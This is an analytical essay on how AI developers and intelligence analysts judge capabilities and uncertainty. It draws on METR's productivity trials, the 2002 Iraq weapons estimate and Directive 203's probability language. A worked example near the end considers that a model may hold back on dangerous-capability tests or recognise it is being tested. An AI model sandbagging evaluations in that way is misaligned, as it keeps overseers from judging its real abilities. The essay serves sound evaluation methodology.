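AI developers also ask their own staff how useful a model is, especially to learn whether it could speed up AI research. METR tested how well people can judge this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

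The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers' own task-by-task time records contradicted their overall impression. Becker and colleagues also examined screen recordings and found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown. They warn that the result may not apply to other programmers or later tools. In an earlier trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a set task and estimated that AI saved about 21% of their time, though with a wide margin of error. Both estimates could be right, because the Google engineers were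 working on an assigned task rather than on projects they already knew well.

The slowdown is barely distinguishable from no effect. METR's 95% interval ran from about 2% to 39% more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduces the estimate from METR's data, but uses a method better suited to small samples and gets an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. Both intervals are far from the 20% saving the programmers believed AI gave them. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

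METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably speeding people up by then, and that the study understated the effect because those who benefited most did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder.

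This also makes later assessments harder. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so researchers lose the comparison they need to measure its effect. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, along with other methods.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI. This can differ from how much faster they worked if AI leads them to choose different tasks. O'Reilly puts the resulting estimates at 1.4 to 2 times. The true gain could be that large, but METR's first study is a good reason not to take such answers at face value.

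*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds that self-reported gains are generally far above independently measured ones. It compares METR's trial with a study in which Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain, and attributes the gap solely to the method of measurement because the models were of similar age. But the two studies also involved different people working on different code, so the comparison doesn't support attributing the gap to measurement alone. Still, the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own work on their own projects, which a difference in setting cannot explain.

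METR's result may not show which way the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 were likely to err. METR asked people about time saved on familiar tasks, and someone who overestimates that may still underestimate a model's ability to replace a researcher. If staff tend to overrate that ability too, they should be more likely to say that a model has crossed a threshold for automated research, so their saying that it has not would be somewhat reassuring.

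### Whether the errors lean one way

Taken at face value, the record suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate how well models will do on tests. Most of the panels' estimates were far too low. Forecasts of practical effects are more mixed. People underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated public concern, misuse of GPT-2 and the time that AI saved experienced programmers in early 2025.

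The memorable cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of error happens. People still talk about GPT-2 because a company held back a model that looks harmless now, and forecasting organisations highlight their most surprising results. Few people will remember accurate forecasts, such as the one in which 421 forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%.

The errors found so far also include too many underestimates, because many AI forecasts are still open and underestimates can be discovered sooner. If an expert predicts that something will not happen until 2030 and it happens in 2025, we know right away that she underestimated progress, but we can't know that she overestimated it until after 2030. The forecasts about LiveCodeBench Pro and the virology threshold were both of this kind. Questions with a fixed date that has already passed avoid this problem, and the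 survey for 2025 found both overestimates and underestimates. The 2022 tournament avoids most of the problem too, and its underestimates were large, so the tendency to underestimate test scores is probably real but weaker than it looks.

Forecasters also can't safely correct for last year's error. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts that year had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She made new predictions in January 2026, and by early March her forecast of METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for human-level AI to later dates during 2025, then to earlier dates in 2026.

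It is easier to find overconfidence in past estimates than a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a mathematics result that came three years later, and the programmers in METR's trial still believed AI had sped them up after recording times that contradicted this. A developer would therefore do better to widen its margin for error than to raise every estimate by a fixed amount. Under the EU's Code, developers are already meant to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they set that margin. To do this with their own assessments, they would have to start attaching probabilities to their findings and checking them against what happens.

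## How the 2002 Iraq weapons estimate carried earlier errors forward

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave the president and Congress their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, which attached levels of confidence to their judgements. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of these weapons in 1991 and 1992. The agencies were also wrong about chemical and nuclear weapons, and were roughly right only about missiles.

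Two American inquiries traced the errors through the agencies' files. The first produced the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which all nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the committee supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The second was the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge. It found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, as the Arms Control Association reported, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) gives the fullest account of the judgement on biological weapons. Lord Butler's British inquiry reported in July 2004.

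### From "cannot confirm" to "has"

The biological judgement became firmer over five years:

| Date | What the analysts judged | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Iraq was hiding parts of its old programme and would probably wait for sanctions or inspections to ease before making more | Iraq's admissions about its work before 1991 |
| 1999 | Iraq was "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents | Past behaviour; UN inspectors had left in 1998 |
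| December 2000 | A single credible source suggested that Iraq had produced agents, but the agencies could not confirm it | Curveball |
| October 2001 | Iraq was still producing at least three agents | Curveball |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons, and its programme is larger and more advanced than before 1991 | Mostly Curveball |

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who described mobile factories. The agencies admitted in December 2000 that they were relying on one person and could not confirm his story. Ten months later, CIA analysts left out that caution in a paper that also relied on him. He had supplied more reports in the meantime, but they were not independent confirmation of his story.

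The agencies then wrote the 2002 estimate in 19 days. To save time, the officers in charge began with wording from existing papers and built the estimate on twelve earlier products. They held one all-day meeting with analysts and did not send the draft to outside experts. A senior official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus". Many foreign intelligence services did share the general suspicion of Iraq, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already disagreed with the CIA about the most important piece of nuclear evidence.

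### What Curveball contributed

The CIA had no direct access to Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and gave the results to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which passed on almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Defense Department officers considered themselves a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed.

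His story also made sense to them. Mobile factories would explain why inspectors had found nothing, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. Their finding was much stronger evidence that Iraq could have built such a factory than that it had built one.

The estimate cited several sources for the mobile factories. Curveball had provided about 100 reports, and three other people had provided one each. One of the three took back his story in October 2003. Another had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the Defense Department's intelligence service had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. The service did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember which reports the notice covered, and by July they were using his claims again.

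The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". According to the WMD Commission, the analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

### Where the doubts disappeared

People in the CIA had reasons to doubt Curveball long before the estimate. In May 2000 an American officer met him to look for medical signs that he had survived the biological accident he described. The test was inconclusive, but Curveball appeared hungover and spoke excellent English, a language his handlers had said he did not speak. By early 2001 the handlers were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators.

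The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew about these warnings, but analysts at other agencies mostly did not. The CIA's analysts also had satellite images of a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile factories used. The analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites.

The most serious warning came around the time of the estimate, when a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. The representative said Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The division chief said he passed this on, but he didn't think it was very important because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. He did not yet know how much depended on this one source.

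By December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director knew about the doubts and how much depended on Curveball. He called a meeting, where one of the division's managers argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. A weapons analyst, whom the assistant regarded as the "master" of the case, defended Curveball. The assistant then wrote a summary that opened with the reasons for believing Curveball and mentioned only in a question-and-answer section near the end that the handlers might have changed their minds.

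On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile factories to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive notes that both American inquiries traced it mainly to Curveball. Powell had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him of the doubts about Curveball. The division chief says he warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and the deputy director. Tenet denies it, and the deputy director does not remember being warned. The commission could not settle the dispute, but it found that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it upwards.

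The handlers may have added to the confusion. Drogin and Goetz (2005) interviewed five senior German intelligence officials for *The Curveball Saga*, which reports that Curveball's handlers said they had told the Americans his information was "not proven". But the commission reports that the handling service officially supported his reporting throughout this period, and that its representative at the lunch had said the service would deny his doubts if asked. An American official could therefore find statements from the same service to support either trusting or doubting Curveball.

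### Layering and its arithmetic

The Senate committee considers it legitimate, and often useful, for analysts to build on earlier judgements, a practice called layering, if they carry the combined uncertainty forward. It found several cases of layering in the 2002 estimate where analysts had not carried that uncertainty forward.

Its clearest example concerns chemical weapons. Analysts thought a certain type of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. When they saw such trucks in satellite images, they judged that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From this they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Readers of the estimate saw this conclusion but did not learn how much it depended on the trucks.

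The analysts also misread the images because they did not know how much satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had grown. The United States had more than doubled it from 2001 to 2002, and some of the extra activity that the analysts took to be new may simply not have been photographed before. Government image analysts later judged that the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

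Layering judgements lowers the confidence an analyst should have in the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on four independent judgements, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The analyst could be fairly confident in every step and still be more likely than not to have made a mistake somewhere. That mistake would make the argument fail, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

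The calculation changes if all four judgements come from one person. Suppose there is an 80% chance that he is telling the truth, and that his four claims are either all true or all false:

| Outcome | Four independent sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| All four claims are true | 41% | 80% |
| At least one claim is true | 99.8% | 80% |
| All four claims are false | 0.2% | 20% |

Claims that share a source are more likely to all be true than claims from separate sources, but they are also a hundred times more likely to all be false. This matters most when analysts use several reports to corroborate one claim. A reader who thinks that four people independently reported mobile factories may consider it almost impossible that all four are wrong. But if three of them seem believable mostly because they agree with the fourth, Curveball, the chance that all four are wrong is much closer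 to the chance that Curveball is lying.

The agencies did not publish percentages like these, and their judgements were only partly independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports the commission's finding that Curveball affected assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. A reader who treated the biological and chemical judgements as separate evidence of Iraq's intentions was therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

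### Correcting for the last mistake

The analysts had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they had judged that it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. They had also thought Iraq might have made as much as 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres.

More suspicion was reasonable after this, and the commission does not blame the analysts for starting with the theory that Iraq still had weapons. They went wrong when they began to require proof that Iraq had none. If an informant said there were no weapons, they tended to think he was lying or ignorant. In a paper for a senior policymaker, the CIA took "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden its mobile factories well.

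If an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons and that inspectors would miss them 70% of the time, one empty search should lower her estimate to about 74%, and three independent ones should lower it to about 58%. If she instead assumes that inspectors would always miss the weapons, her estimate will still be 80% after a hundred empty searches, because she would expect them to find nothing whether or not the weapons exist.

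The British made a similar mistake. Butler's inquiry found that analysts had tended to overreact to earlier errors, and that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the accepted view. Analysts in both countries had learned that they could be badly wrong about Iraq, and they took this as a reason to raise their estimates. It was at least as good a reason to widen their margins of error.

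Israeli analysts made the opposite mistake in 1973. They believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Good information supported this at first, but in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt decided to fight a more limited war without waiting for those weapons. The Israelis kept the old theory and explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The analysts had known what might prove them wrong, but they were watching Egypt's weapons rather than Sadat's plan, which had changed.

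### The dissent over nuclear weapons

The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth about the nuclear programme. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and called this "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

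The State Department's bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. It was also the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme; it saw evidence of a limited effort at most. The Energy Department still accepted that conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. One witness denied that the Energy Department had faced political pressure, but conceded that it had not wanted to say just before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding.

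Officials who read the full classified estimate could see both dissents, but other readers saw less. In an earlier paper, the CIA wrote that "some" analysts favoured a conventional use such as rockets, but added that the Army's weapons experts considered this highly unlikely. Those experts later told the commission that they had not known how precisely the tubes had to be made for the Iraqi rocket, or for the Italian rocket it was based on. The CIA had become more confident because another agency agreed with it, without finding out whether that agency had done the analysis to support its view.

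Tenet, who was head of the CIA and the president's chief intelligence adviser, told the Senate committee that he first heard about the disagreement over the tubes in September 2002, although analysts had been arguing about it since the spring of 2001. On 4 October the CIA published a paper based on the estimate. According to a 2011 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the CIA removed phrases such as "we judge" and played down the divisions between agencies. The public was less likely than the president to learn that the government's nuclear specialists rejected the main nuclear evidence.

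### Whether better methods would have changed the answer

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who led a small team studying the Iraq failure, criticises the analysts' methods in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He says they ignored negative evidence and failed to test other explanations. He also faults the official inquiries for political bias and hindsight, and for not comparing Iraq with other cases.

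But Jervis argued that better methods would have lowered the analysts' confidence without reversing their conclusion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and accepted years of sanctions that he might have ended by cooperating. It was more plausible that he was hiding something than that he had destroyed his weapons and kept behaving as if he hadn't.

This seems broadly right. The commission says that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know, but it does not claim that they could have discovered the whole truth. But one source had told the agencies that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. That would not have been enough to change the conclusion, but it gave the analysts a serious alternative to consider.

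Lower confidence could still have mattered. An official who is almost certain that weapons exist will see little point in giving inspectors more time, but a few more months of inspections could be very valuable to one who thinks the chance is 60%. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and their findings contradicted parts of the nuclear and biological assessments. The CIA responded to the findings about the tubes by suggesting that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

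### The dispute over political pressure

Both American inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and the commission says every analyst it asked denied that it had. But the White House refused to let the Senate committee see the president's daily intelligence briefings. The commission did see the briefings on Iraq's weapons, but it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments", according to its statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

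The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes that the way the agencies' judgements changed in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The signs it cites include the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, the rushed estimate and the unusual number of dissents.

FPRI's essay goes further and blames indirect pressure. Officials kept asking the same questions, and analysts could guess which answers they wanted. It also notes that no earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tonnes. The agencies took the new upper figure of 500 tonnes from the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War, more than ten years earlier. After publishing their conclusions, they were also reluctant to revise them because that would have meant publicly admitting a mistake.

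The biological estimates began to rise in 2000, before Bush took office, so political pressure in 2002 cannot explain the whole failure. Pressure better explains why qualifications were missing from the public papers. Analysts may not notice when they adjust their conclusions to please someone, so their denials are only moderate evidence that they did not do so.

Politicians could have misrepresented the estimates even if nobody had pressured the analysts. In the Congressional Record (2006), a senator speaking for the committee's Democrats called the administration's case for war "fundamentally misleading". The Democrats objected that officials had described Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the agencies had.

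### The reforms

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parts of the act also addressed the problems with the Iraq estimate. It created a Director of National Intelligence who does not run the CIA, so that the president's main intelligence adviser would have less reason to favour one agency's view.

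The act also requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, which means looking seriously for other explanations of the evidence. Analysts who think a judgement is biased or political must be able to take their concerns to another official, outside their own management, who can advise them, arbitrate and begin an inquiry. The act calls for common standards of analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to weigh evidence and state their confidence.

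The case for making alternative analysis compulsory is fairly strong, because people are least likely to ask others to challenge their conclusions when they are sure they are right. In 2002 the agencies had ways to challenge their assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the other side, but the Senate committee found that they had not used these methods on Iraq's weapons.

Compulsory challenges are less clearly effective. Jervis notes that Israeli intelligence assigned a team to argue against its assessment of Iraq but found the team's arguments unpersuasive. He also cites research that casts doubt on the value of appointing a devil's advocate. Colleagues may find it easy to dismiss someone whose job is to disagree. The commission supported such teams but considered them insufficient, because analysts also have to test each piece of evidence as it arrives.

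The Defense Department's service began attaching warnings about fabricators to the original reports from those sources, so analysts no longer had to remember the warnings. This change was simpler and may have been more useful. But in 2005 the agencies still had no system for finding every finished paper that had relied on a particular source, so they could withdraw a bad report without knowing which conclusions to reconsider.

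### What the case can teach AI developers

Writers on AI have mostly drawn lessons from the decision to invade Iraq, and few from the weapons estimate. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* argues that the attacks of 11 September gave power to officials who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. The author thinks an AI disaster could likewise empower people with extreme plans that have little to do with its cause, and that they might carry out those plans badly. The essay mentions only in passing that the intelligence agencies may have overcorrected after underestimating Iraq before 1991, although that is the part most relevant to capability assessments.

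The Iraq case differs from AI most clearly in access to the evidence. The CIA spent years asking to question Curveball, and when it did in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. A developer that doubts an old result can usually test the model again within days, so it has much less excuse for relying on an old assessment. But it has to change the test, because repeating the same weak elicitation will probably produce the same failure.

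Developers are also more likely to make Israel's mistake than America's. The American analysts saw no weapons and concluded that Iraq was hiding them, whereas a developer making a rule-out sees no dangerous ability and concludes that there is none. It may then keep believing this after the model or its users have changed. The Iraq case is a closer comparison when a model may recognise that it is being tested. But a developer that attributes every clean result to concealment can't learn anything from those results.

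American intelligence agencies wrote the Iraq estimate, and elected politicians decided whether to go to war. At an AI company, the same executives are often responsible for both the assessment and the release, and they have money at stake. They may not need to pressure their analysts if everyone in the company already knows the planned release date.

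## How analysts record assumptions, confidence and changes of judgement

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his colleagues on the board that approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

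Kent's remedy was a short table that tied each expression to a range of odds. Some colleagues liked it, others laughed, and a group he called the "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers would ignore the definitions, however carefully writers followed them. He gave up trying to get the whole government to adopt the table. Wark's later survey, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but a lot of disagreement about other expressions.

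Kent also wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all. Officials who read the word would then know to make contingency plans, provided that analysts didn't use it so often that it lost its meaning. AI developers now use "cannot rule out" in much the same way, and overuse could make it meaningless too. If a developer says it about every new model, readers will stop asking whether the chance is 2% or 40%.

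### What Directive 203 requires

The agencies kept experimenting, and in January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA. The agencies got common rules only after Congress demanded them in 2004. The National Intelligence University, the agencies' own university, lists the 2002 Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

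Those rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and fixes seven ranges of probability. It also allows a second set of words for the same ranges, such as "remote" for "almost no chance". Kent's scale had fewer steps:

| Directive 203 | Chance | Kent's nearest term | Chance |
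|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | none | |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none | |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

An event with a 90% chance is "almost certain" on Kent's scale but "very likely" under the directive, so readers need to know which scale the writer used. The ranges are also wide. "Very unlikely" covers both 6% and 19%, a difference that matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe.

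The directive distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that estimate is. Suppose two testers both put a model's success rate on a hacking task at 10%. One has seen 20 successes in 200 attempts, and the other is guessing from the model's general ability. If the model then succeeds in five of ten new attempts, the first tester's estimate rises only to about 12%, but the second tester should abandon his. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

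Analysts must also separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. They should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change their judgement. Similarly, the EU's Code has AI developers list the conditions under which their safety case would fail.

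Under the rule most relevant to reuse, an analyst writing about a topic her agency has covered before should say whether her main judgements agree with the earlier ones, and what new information or reasoning led to any difference. Stock phrases are not enough. The rule would have required the CIA analysts who wrote in 2001 that Iraq was still producing biological agents to explain why they had dropped their earlier caveat that they could not confirm it.

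The rule is weaker when nothing seems to have changed. Regular products such as daily reports don't have to confirm that they agree with earlier editions, and an analyst can truthfully write "our judgement is unchanged" without saying how uncertain the judgement was to begin with. Developers usually reuse an old assessment that ruled out a capability when nothing seems to have changed.

### Checking assumptions and comparing explanations

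Analysts have to notice an assumption before they can record it. To help them do this, the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook of analytic methods, recommends a key assumptions check. The analysts write out their current conclusion and list every premise behind it, stated or unstated. They then ask why each premise must be true and in what circumstances it would fail. Finally, they keep only the premises that must be true for the conclusion to hold.

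A developer might conclude that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network because it failed twenty hard hacking tasks. This conclusion assumes that the tasks resemble real break-ins, that the testers' software is about as good as an attacker's, that the model was trying to succeed, and that the released version is no better than the one tested. A tester who checks each assumption may find that she has evidence for only the first two.

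The analysis of competing hypotheses goes further by comparing explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the relevant evidence, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from 2 (fits very well) to −2 (conflicts strongly). For the twenty failures, the table might look like this:

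| Evidence | The model lacks the ability | The testers set it up badly | The model held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed all twenty tasks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A second set-up did not raise its score | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| It solved easier tasks that need most of the same skills | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its private reasoning never mentioned a test | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **−1** |

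The analyst drops evidence that fits every explanation, including the twenty failures. This may surprise a developer who regarded the failures as the main finding. She then adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Here, bad set-up has the most evidence against it, and the other two explanations tie.

Next she checks how much the result depends on a few items. If the second set-up was as poor as the first, the −2 becomes 0 and the "bad set-up" explanation moves from last place to first. So the conclusion depends heavily on whether anyone checked the second set-up. She reports her conclusion and lists what to look for next. Briefly training the model on similar tasks would be a useful test, because a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability.

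The tie shows one of the method's faults, which is that the table has no place for how likely the analyst thought each explanation was before seeing any evidence. Suppose she thought inability was ten times as likely as holding back. If the evidence fits both about equally, she should still think so. Ignoring supporting evidence is also a fault. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that an explanation with four items strongly supporting it and one strongly contradicting it scores −2, and so loses to an explanation that has almost no support but only mild evidence against it.

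### Testing competing hypotheses on analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the method, while the others worked as they liked. Each analyst read about a man from an invented region with four tribes and estimated the probability that he belonged to each. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. They also knew which of the twelve the man had.

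The right answers come from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the probability of seeing those characteristics in one of its members, then scales the results to add up to 100%. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the answers are:

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
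| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Analysts who used the method gave estimates that differed from the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for analysts who did not use it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points better with the method to 11 points worse, so a large benefit looks unlikely, at least on a task like this one.

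Both groups did badly. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, and someone who ignored the man's characteristics and gave the population shares would have been off by only 9.5. The analysts would have done much better to start from the shares and adjust them cautiously.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers report one experiment. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using the method took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Ignoring the shares favoured the wrong tribe, because a calculation from the published figures shows that the man's characteristics alone fit Acanda, the smallest tribe, slightly better than Conda. With the method, 9 of 25 analysts chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of 24 without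 it.

The method changed how people worked. Fifteen of the 25 checked how far their conclusion depended on particular items of evidence, and only one of the others did. The 25 were also much better at judging which characteristics were useful, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that most of the trained analysts did not follow it. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each explanation, so the experiment tested the method as people use it after half a day's training. They can also point out that the task listed all four tribes at the start, which left the method little chance to help by making analysts think of explanations they had missed. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do even worse on messy real problems. That may be too pessimistic, because the missing explanation is often the one that matters there, as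 it was with Iraq. But it is up to the agencies that teach the method to show that it works, and they have adopted most such techniques without testing them rigorously. There also seems to be no comparable test of the key assumptions check.

### What improves accuracy

Simple arithmetic helped the same analysts much more. The probabilities they gave the four tribes added up to an average of 177% among those using the method and 154% among the others. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's answers as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

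Some of the improvement from averaging the analysts' answers had nothing to do with expertise. Averaging random answers also reduced the error, because it pulled every probability towards 25%, which was a decent guess on this task. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts, so the analysts did have knowledge that their individual answers expressed poorly. Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three people, which is a practical number for a developer.

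Short training in probability also improves forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence, gave some of its volunteers less than an hour of training. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the error in stated probabilities, were 6 to 11% better than those of a control group in each of four years. The effect is modest, but it took little training and was measured on predictions about real events.

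The project also combined its volunteers' forecasts and often pushed the average further from 50%. This makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. Their combined evidence supports about 93%, because multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If all three read the same report instead, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. Staff at an AI company who have all seen the same test results are much closer to the second case, so a developer should average their estimates but not push the average towards certainty.

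### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) draws on an unusually good record of forecasts from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the unit recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts but removed them from the finished reports. Outside experts later determined what had happened. In 94% of 1,514 forecasts, the 15 analysts put the probability above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that did not. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the average frequency of the events.

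The analysts erred towards caution. Things they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and things they called 25% likely happened less often. They were most underconfident about the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that moves a forecast *f* away from 50%:

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

With *a* set to 2.2, the value that fitted best, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. A simpler version, which used only the unit's own scale, cut the average gap between stated and actual frequency from 12.7 points to 4.6. The researchers tuned and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They warn other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

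Developers should take that warning seriously. The simpler version of the correction turns a forecast of 10% into 0%. This helps on average across hundreds of political questions, but a developer that turned a 10% chance of a dangerous capability into none would have discarded the most important part of its estimate. Forecasters have also been overconfident about AI, so making their forecasts more extreme, as the Canadian correction does, could worsen the error.

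The main analysis, which produced the good score, left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. It also left out forecasts that used words such as "could" and "might", which the unit thought too imprecise to express as a number. Counting those as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so omitting them doesn't explain the good score. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, converted verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found that analysts forecast accurately but with too little confidence.

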